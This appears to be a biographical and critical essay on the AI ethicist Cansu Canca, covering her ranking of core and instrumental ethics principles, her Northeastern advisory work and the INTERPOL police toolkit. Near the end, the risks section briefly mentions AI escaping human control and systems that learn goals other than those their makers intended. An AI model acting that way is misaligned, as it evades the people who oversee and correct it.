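Tracing contacts by hand is slow and relies on sick people remembering whom they met over two weeks. It also shows officials where patients went and whom they saw. With the app Canca describes, users would learn only that they had been exposed, and the authorities would see only a list of infected and suspected cases. The app could store encrypted, anonymous records of encounters on the phone. She wanted its code to be open and wanted ethics experts and rights advocates to audit it.

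She argued that the app had to be mandatory because a voluntary one leaves too many gaps. Only about a sixth of Singapore's population had downloaded its app. People who refuse also limit the autonomy of others, who then lack the information to protect themselves. A lockdown, which she describes as quarantine for the whole population, restricts everyone far more than an app does.

Canca's mandate keeps privacy and gives up consent, both of which the Box lists under autonomy. She thinks it would serve both autonomy and health better than tracing by hand or a lockdown, in which case neither has to be sacrificed to the other. But her claim that this was "the only ethical option" was too strong, because it depended on the app working well enough to shorten lockdowns, which nobody could know in the spring of 2020. If people had to use the app and stay at home as well, the mandate would be one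 more restriction. Enforcement would also bring back some of the intrusion, since officials would have to check that people carried a working phone.

In *Contact tracing apps*, Lanzing (2020) raised concerns that would apply even to a secure and effective app, including coercion and the power of companies that control data. She also questioned designs that treat privacy as mere anonymity and an individual right, when it may be a social value.

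### Testing the ranking

Lanzing's point about privacy raises a difficulty for Canca's scheme. Suppose a hospital clerk reads a patient's file out of curiosity, tells nobody and never acts on it. The patient comes to no harm and makes the same choices as before, yet most people would say the clerk has wronged her. Canca could answer that the clerk failed to respect the patient's autonomy by ignoring her wishes about who may read the file. But then privacy is part of autonomy, and no other safeguard can fully replace it. Canca could still rank privacy below autonomy, but she would have to give up the claim that it is interchangeable with other safeguards.

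Not all writers separate core from supporting principles as Canca does. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also gives transparency a supporting role. In *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI* (2024), Andes, Lau and colleagues cite Canca's paper but count explicability and accountability among six core principles.

Canca sends the harder cases, in which core principles conflict, to experts who apply moral theories. But the theories disagree too, and the Lab acknowledges in its guide that the principles inherit their conflicts. An expert's choice of a utilitarian analysis over a Kantian one may therefore decide the case. If a full analysis leaves several options equally permissible, Canca lets the organisation choose according to the value it prioritises. This is her reason for a company to have its own principles. But it also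 lets a company decide how much autonomy or safety matters for people who had no say in its priorities.

Andes and colleagues propose a method based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that each duty binds us unless a stronger one outweighs it. Under this method, people consider the case and judge intuitively which principle is stronger. In their example, street lamps with cameras and microphones could help to solve crimes but would record passers-by without consent. They judge that autonomy outweighs the benefit.

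They acknowledge K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert's objection that such judgments may reflect only personal opinion, and reply that some disagreement may be unavoidable. Canca calls Clouser and Gert's paper excellent, so she would probably find this method incomplete. But her own procedure also ends in a choice that no theory determines.

### Munn's criticism

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, rejects AI ethics principles altogether. He calls them meaningless because companies can define words such as "fairness" to suit themselves, isolated because the industry and the training for it largely ignore ethics, and toothless because there is no penalty for breaking them. He cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions. He also thinks work on principles takes money and talent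 from more effective projects.

Munn cites Canca's paper twice as an example of attempts to put principles into practice, but does not discuss her argument. He sees two obstacles to all such attempts. Developers must reconcile competing principles and then turn the result into features of a system.

Canca agrees that vague lists have not helped, and she presents principles as only a first step. Her ranking partly removes Munn's first obstacle, since it shows which conflicts a team can resolve by substitution. It is a weaker answer to the charge that principles are meaningless. Canca notes that justice can mean equal treatment, equal opportunity or protection of the worst off. These can conflict within a single core principle, and the Box does not specify which should take priority. For example, a firm that ignores gender treats applicants equally in one sense, while a firm that corrects for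 past discrimination pursues equal opportunity.

Her paper offers no solution to the problem of enforcement. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, had already argued that medicine's principles may work less well in AI, because developers lack common aims, established professional norms, proven methods and strong legal accountability. Canca tries to supply a method, but her scheme cannot supply the other three. The principles may still apply to AI. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) defends borrowing them on the ground that they belong to a common morality that covers all human conduct.

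Munn's proposals are closer to Canca's than his title suggests. He recommends attention to social injustice, but also audits, transparency and accountability, two of which appear in the Box. The main difference is that he wants his proposals backed by lawsuits, fines and bans.

### Later use of the scheme

The police organisation INTERPOL and UNICRI, a United Nations research institute on crime and justice, have adopted the distinction in a toolkit for police forces, launched in June 2023 (INTERPOL, 2023). INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) cites Canca's paper for the idea that instrumental principles help achieve core ones. It lists five core principles: lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Police may trade instrumental principles against each other, such as accuracy against explainability, but must uphold the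 core principles at all times.

That instruction leaves out Canca's warning that core principles can conflict. They do in the toolkit's example of software that searches confiscated phones for evidence of child abuse, which protects children by intruding on the privacy of everyone who exchanged messages with the suspect. INTERPOL and UNICRI resolve this conflict with the legal test of necessity and proportionality, so they combine her ranking with the kind of human rights reasoning that she had thought could not settle such cases.

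The Boston Global Forum's *Operationalizing AI Ethics* (2025) recommended her paper as "influential" but did not test its argument. The service that AI Ethics Lab describes in *AI Ethics Analysis* requires an evaluation with the Box.

Other recent research seems to focus more on the problems Canca identified than on her solution. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that ethics frameworks have changed how companies design AI. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) blame abstract language and a lack of practical guidance. They developed their own open-source tool with people from industry.

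*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) used Australia's AI principles to classify the written instructions that developers give to AI coding agents. It found that the principles overlap, so that an instruction may serve well-being through reliability, which is the mixing of levels that Canca had described. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) repeats the objection that principles can conflict without indicating which takes precedence, and urges software engineers to draw on other traditions such as utilitarian and duty ethics. Canca also turns to moral theory in hard cases, but she would leave its application to ethics experts.

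## Northeastern University, advisory work and public honours

Canca was already running AI Ethics Lab when Northeastern University in Boston began building an institute to research cooperation between people and AI. The university set aside $50 million and planned to hire as many as 30 faculty members, according to Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern University launches Institute for Experiential Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Institute for Experiential AI defines its subject as "AI with a human in the loop", meaning that people assist a system while it works and the system extends what they can do. It launched publicly on 6 April 2022, according to Merino's *COS leaders share experience at launch of Northeastern Institute for Experiential AI* (2022). The institute now has more than 90 faculty members from across the university.

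### From ethics lead to director

Canca told Building AI Boston in March 2026 that Northeastern had asked her for "a similar function" to the Lab's while it was building the Institute for Experiential AI. Her university profile gives no starting date, but she had joined by August 2022, when Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy* (2022) described her as research associate professor and ethics lead. Her CERN biography, from her time as Ethics Lead, also describes her as "co-leading" the institute's responsible AI practice. By July 2024 she was Director of Responsible AI Practice, a title she still held in 2026. The institute's *Our People* lists her as one of five leaders, under executive director Samuel Scarpino.

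Canca is a research associate professor in Northeastern University's Department of Philosophy and Religion. Her university profile also lists the same rank as "Associate Research Professor." Building AI Boston introduced her as an associate professor, omitting "research." The distinction matters because research professors at American universities usually work outside the tenure track. She is also affiliated with the university's Ethics Institute and the DATA Initiative at its business school.

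### What the Practice does

The Responsible AI Practice advises organisations that build or use AI. It recommends that new clients begin with an assessment of how mature their practices are, followed by a plan of action. It then offers four services: governance, assessment of particular products, on-demand advice and training. Most of these closely match the Lab's four services, with on-demand advice the main addition, and Northeastern says that the PiE Model is now the basis of the institute's framework. The Practice also audits models for bias and transparency, which requires computer scientists as well as philosophers.

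Northeastern University's *RAI Practice* (2025) lists a team that includes the AI ethicist Daniel Tigard, the research scientist Annika Schoene and Laura Haaber Ihle, Canca's collaborator from AI Ethics Lab. The Practice offers a masterclass for executives and a free certificate course on the ethics and governance of generative AI.

Clients with harder questions can turn to the AI Ethics Advisory Board, which Canca co-chaired at its launch in 2022 with Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the institute's director of research. The board has more than 40 members, from universities, hospitals and companies including Honeywell. When an organisation submits a question, the board picks a few members with relevant expertise to work out an answer. "This is not a review board or a compliance board," Canca said in Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible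 future*. She wanted its members to answer the client's question and also advance the practice of AI ethics generally.

This fits her earlier complaint about review boards. In 2026 she was just as critical of the usual company arrangement, a five-person committee that meets every two months and a one-page policy that "basically says be good". Her board instead chooses experts to suit each question. But clients decide which questions to send, so a company can avoid asking one if it expects an unwelcome answer.

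The institute advertises the board's guidance as independent and "conflict-free". Canca's point that universities have no product to sell is only partly true of her own post, because the institute offers consulting and corporate memberships and therefore has an interest in keeping its clients. Its researchers still depend less on any one client than that client's own staff would.

On 20 June 2025 Canca hosted a workshop on "embedded ethicists", people who work alongside developers in a laboratory or product team. The Institute for Experiential AI's *Who Are Embedded Ethicists?* (2025) set out the questions for the hour: where they come from, what training they need, what they do on the team and what tensions arise with developers. The PiE Model relies on people in this role, but seven years after the Lab began to use the model, the profession still had no settled training or job description.

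The Practice also runs a workshop series for small audiences of students, researchers, entrepreneurs and NGO staff. A commentator usually responds to the speaker. The session on 19 February 2026 covered building measures and tools for responsible AI at Twitter and the US Census Bureau. In a summary in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), the speaker acknowledges that fairness, accountability and transparency leave much ambiguity about what to do in a real setting. In 2020, Canca had made the same complaint about lists of principles.

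### Ethics by design

Companies often bring Canca a model and ask whether it is fair. In her 2024 interview with Northeastern University, she said that claiming to have optimised a system for fairness "means absolutely nothing" until someone defines fairness, and that the right definition varies by project.

Suppose, for example, that 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. Even if software could identify these people perfectly, the bank would have to choose between two definitions of fairness. If the bank lent only to people who would repay, it would treat equally reliable borrowers alike but approve 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To approve both groups at the same rate, it would have to refuse some men who would repay or lend to some women who would not.

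Canca calls her approach to such choices "ethics by design". An organisation makes the value judgment and then has to "turn it into a design action". In the loan example, the bank would choose a definition, build it into what the software optimises and test the result against that definition before release. Canca said in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Navigating the Ethical Challenges for Responsible AI* (2025) that ethics should shape a project's scope and choice of data from the beginning.

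Canca argues that a team cannot avoid these judgments by keeping to the mathematics. Developers optimise a system for a goal such as accuracy, privacy or the time users spend on it, and each goal favours some interests over others. "If you are not deciding, somebody else is deciding," she said in 2026. This is a good answer to an engineer who claims to be neutral, but it leaves open who ought to decide, and the people whom a system affects are seldom present when its designers choose the goal.

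Her example from universities is software that students install so that it can monitor them during online exams. It checks whether they switch tabs, look away from the screen or have someone with them. Canca pointed out that she had looked away many times during the interview because she was thinking. She also asked whether a program with that much access to a student's computer amounts to spyware. She would like universities to consider whether different teaching and exams would make the software unnecessary before they ask the supplier for a more accurate version.

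Canca is unhappy with the names for her field because "ethical AI" suggests a machine that acts as a moral agent and "responsible AI" suggests one that bears responsibility. She means that people should build systems that benefit society and do little harm, respect human autonomy, and treat people fairly. These are the three core principles of her 2020 paper, and she presents them as unchanged.

She thinks universities are well placed to show how this works because they already employ the experts and exist to serve the public. But the summary of her keynote for an education summit, on AI Ethics Lab's *PiE MODEL*, calls them "remarkably slow" to adopt meaningful practices despite that expertise.

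### Her view of AI's risks

In the 2024 interview, Canca said the biggest risk of AI is that it is systematic and efficient, so a badly designed system is "systematically and efficiently bad". A prejudiced program can harm loan applicants at every branch of a bank, far more people than one prejudiced loan officer handles. She added that the same quality makes a good system good everywhere. Another advantage, which she did not mention, is that an auditor can run thousands of test cases through a program and find a consistent bias. This is much harder to do with a loan officer.

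In 2025 Canca and a Northeastern colleague found that safeguards on self-harm in widely used chatbots could fail, according to reports collected by Northeastern Global News. In the same collection, she commented that AI in video games could put players' agency and privacy at risk if the technology became normal.

In her 2026 interview, Canca mentioned extreme risks, such as AI escaping human control, only in passing. She said her work might look as exciting as stopping "Terminators" or as mundane as making sure an insurer covers people when they fall ill, and stressed how important the mundane case is. She also said people need history and philosophy to decide how to use AI, unless they want to let it run the world and become its "little pawns". She gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. She has probably said more elsewhere, since Deep Talks' *How to Solve the Main AI Ethical Puzzles?*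 (2025) was advertised as an hour with her on questions including safe AI and superintelligence.

Canca's account of risk covers systems that do harm because their makers chose a bad goal or bad data. People who fear a loss of control worry about systems that learn a different goal from the good one their makers chose. Ethics by design helps with this problem only if developers can reliably make a system follow the values they have chosen, which current training methods do not guarantee. In the interview, she mentioned AI safety as though it were another name for responsible AI, but this problem needs technical research as well as sound value judgments.

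### Investors as a source of pressure

By 2024 Canca had begun to consider what would make companies adopt responsible AI. She said people usually look to policy for incentives, but "the market is faster, and more agile". If investors favoured companies with good practices, companies would have a reason to improve before the law required it.

Canca collaborated on the *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors*, published through the World Economic Forum. Her biography at AI Ethics Lab describes her as an ethics expert for two working groups of the Forum's AI Governance Alliance, one on companies' use of responsible AI and the other on investors.

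Speed is an advantage, but investors can reward only what they can see, and a company has little reason to publish its failures. Investors also care about harm mainly when it may cost the company money, and that cost often comes from the law. Northeastern Global News' *Why it's important for business executives to lead the way*, a report on one of Canca's executive sessions, makes the business case for AI governance partly by pointing to regulators who "come knocking". So even when investors act before a law takes effect, they may be doing so because they expect it.

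In 2025, Canca said that the risks of irresponsible AI were becoming business risks because customers lose trust. A year later, she conceded that ethics is hard to sell, however often she explains the return on investment, and that it does not necessarily come first among a business's many priorities.

### The police toolkit

Her largest public project outside the university is the *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*. INTERPOL and UNICRI developed it with money from the European Union, and INTERPOL launched it in Singapore on 8 June 2023. UNICRI's *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* lists seven resources besides a user guide:

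- an introduction to responsible AI innovation
- a set of principles
- an organisational roadmap
- a questionnaire on whether the agency is ready for AI
- a questionnaire on the risks of a system
- a workbook for applying the guidance
- a technical reference book.

Canca worked on the toolkit as a consultant on AI ethics and governance. Northeastern Global News' *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically* describes it as "based largely" on her work. UNICRI, however, credits its own AI centre and INTERPOL's innovation centre, a core group of experts that met regularly from November 2020, and consultations with police, industry, academics, judges, prosecutors and human rights specialists. Its web page names no individual authors. Her influence is still clear in the toolkit's structure, which has a roadmap and practical tools much like those of the PiE Model, and in its use of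 her distinction between core and instrumental principles.

Canca says a police force should first ask whether it needs AI at all, because every new tool adds a risk. It should then ask whether it is ready. A force that cannot keep data safe, protect privacy or check for bias should start with modest uses and build up its "ethics muscles". Most forces that are ready will buy a system from a supplier, so they also need to know how often it is likely to fail and in what circumstances. She applies this approach to facial recognition and to routine uses such as transcribing body camera footage and planning patrols.

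Software for planning police patrols can repeat old mistakes. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled one twice as heavily and so recorded more offences there. Software that learns from these records will recommend sending even more officers to that district, and they will record even more offences. Canca suggests adding other data or limiting what the force uses the tool for. She also leaves the decision about how to respond to people, who may decide that a neighbourhood needs social workers or mental health professionals more than patrols.

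By late 2025, thousands of officers had trained with the toolkit, and that year Canca led a session for 60 US police chiefs. INTERPOL and UNICRI were preparing courses for senior officers in five countries.

Such a toolkit can also lend legitimacy to police surveillance, whether or not the systems deserve it. A force that has completed the questionnaires can tell the public that it assessed its cameras with a method from a United Nations institute, even if residents never agreed to them. This worry finds some support in INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*, where INTERPOL writes that it "embraces and encourages" the use of AI in police work and that it designed the consultation partly to foster "broader acceptance" of that use.

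Canca works with the police because she believes they badly need useful tools for extremely difficult tasks and are among the organisations that could do the most harm with bad ones. She argues that nobody trains officers to ask the right questions about technology and ethics, so ethicists need to guide them and press suppliers for better products. Her argument is convincing for the many forces that already use AI and would continue without her. It is less convincing for a force that was hesitating over facial recognition and bought it because the toolkit made the purchase look safe. The number of officers trained does not show which effect is larger. Counting the systems that forces rejected or withdrew after using the toolkit would provide better evidence.

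### Editorial and expert roles

Canca is a founding editor of *AI and Ethics*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. She also serves as an ethics expert for US National Institutes of Health projects and for EU-funded research projects on subjects including robotics, human enhancement and AI for law enforcement. At the IEEE, an international association of engineers, she chairs the committee that sets criteria for a network of AI ethics experts.

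According to the Boston Global Forum, Canca is a board member of its AI World Society, which promotes a framework for AI ethics. The forum calls her studies of AI's effects on society "groundbreaking", but its praise carries less weight than an independent source's would because she is connected to it.

### Honours and listings

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave Canca a Rise25 award in 2024. The awards honoured 25 people in five categories that year for work towards AI that is responsible, trustworthy, inclusive and centred on human dignity. Canca was one of five "Change Agents", a category for people whose work "fosters an AI environment of equality and empowerment". Mozilla's entry on her describes her consulting and her work with the World Economic Forum, the UN and INTERPOL, but does not name a single achievement as the reason for the award.

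She was also named among the "30 Influential Women Advancing AI in Boston" in 2018 and the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" in 2019, a list published by the project of the same name. According to her biography, which doesn't give the year, she was nominated for the "Women in AI" award from the technology news site VentureBeat. The biography also doesn't explain why she was chosen for the two lists, so they show that she was visible in the field early on but are little evidence of how others judged her work.

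The same biography calls her "the first technology and AI ethicist in Turkey". She was certainly early, since the Lab held its first working group in Istanbul in January 2018. But no licence or register defines who counts as an AI ethicist, and the biography does not explain how she established that she was first.
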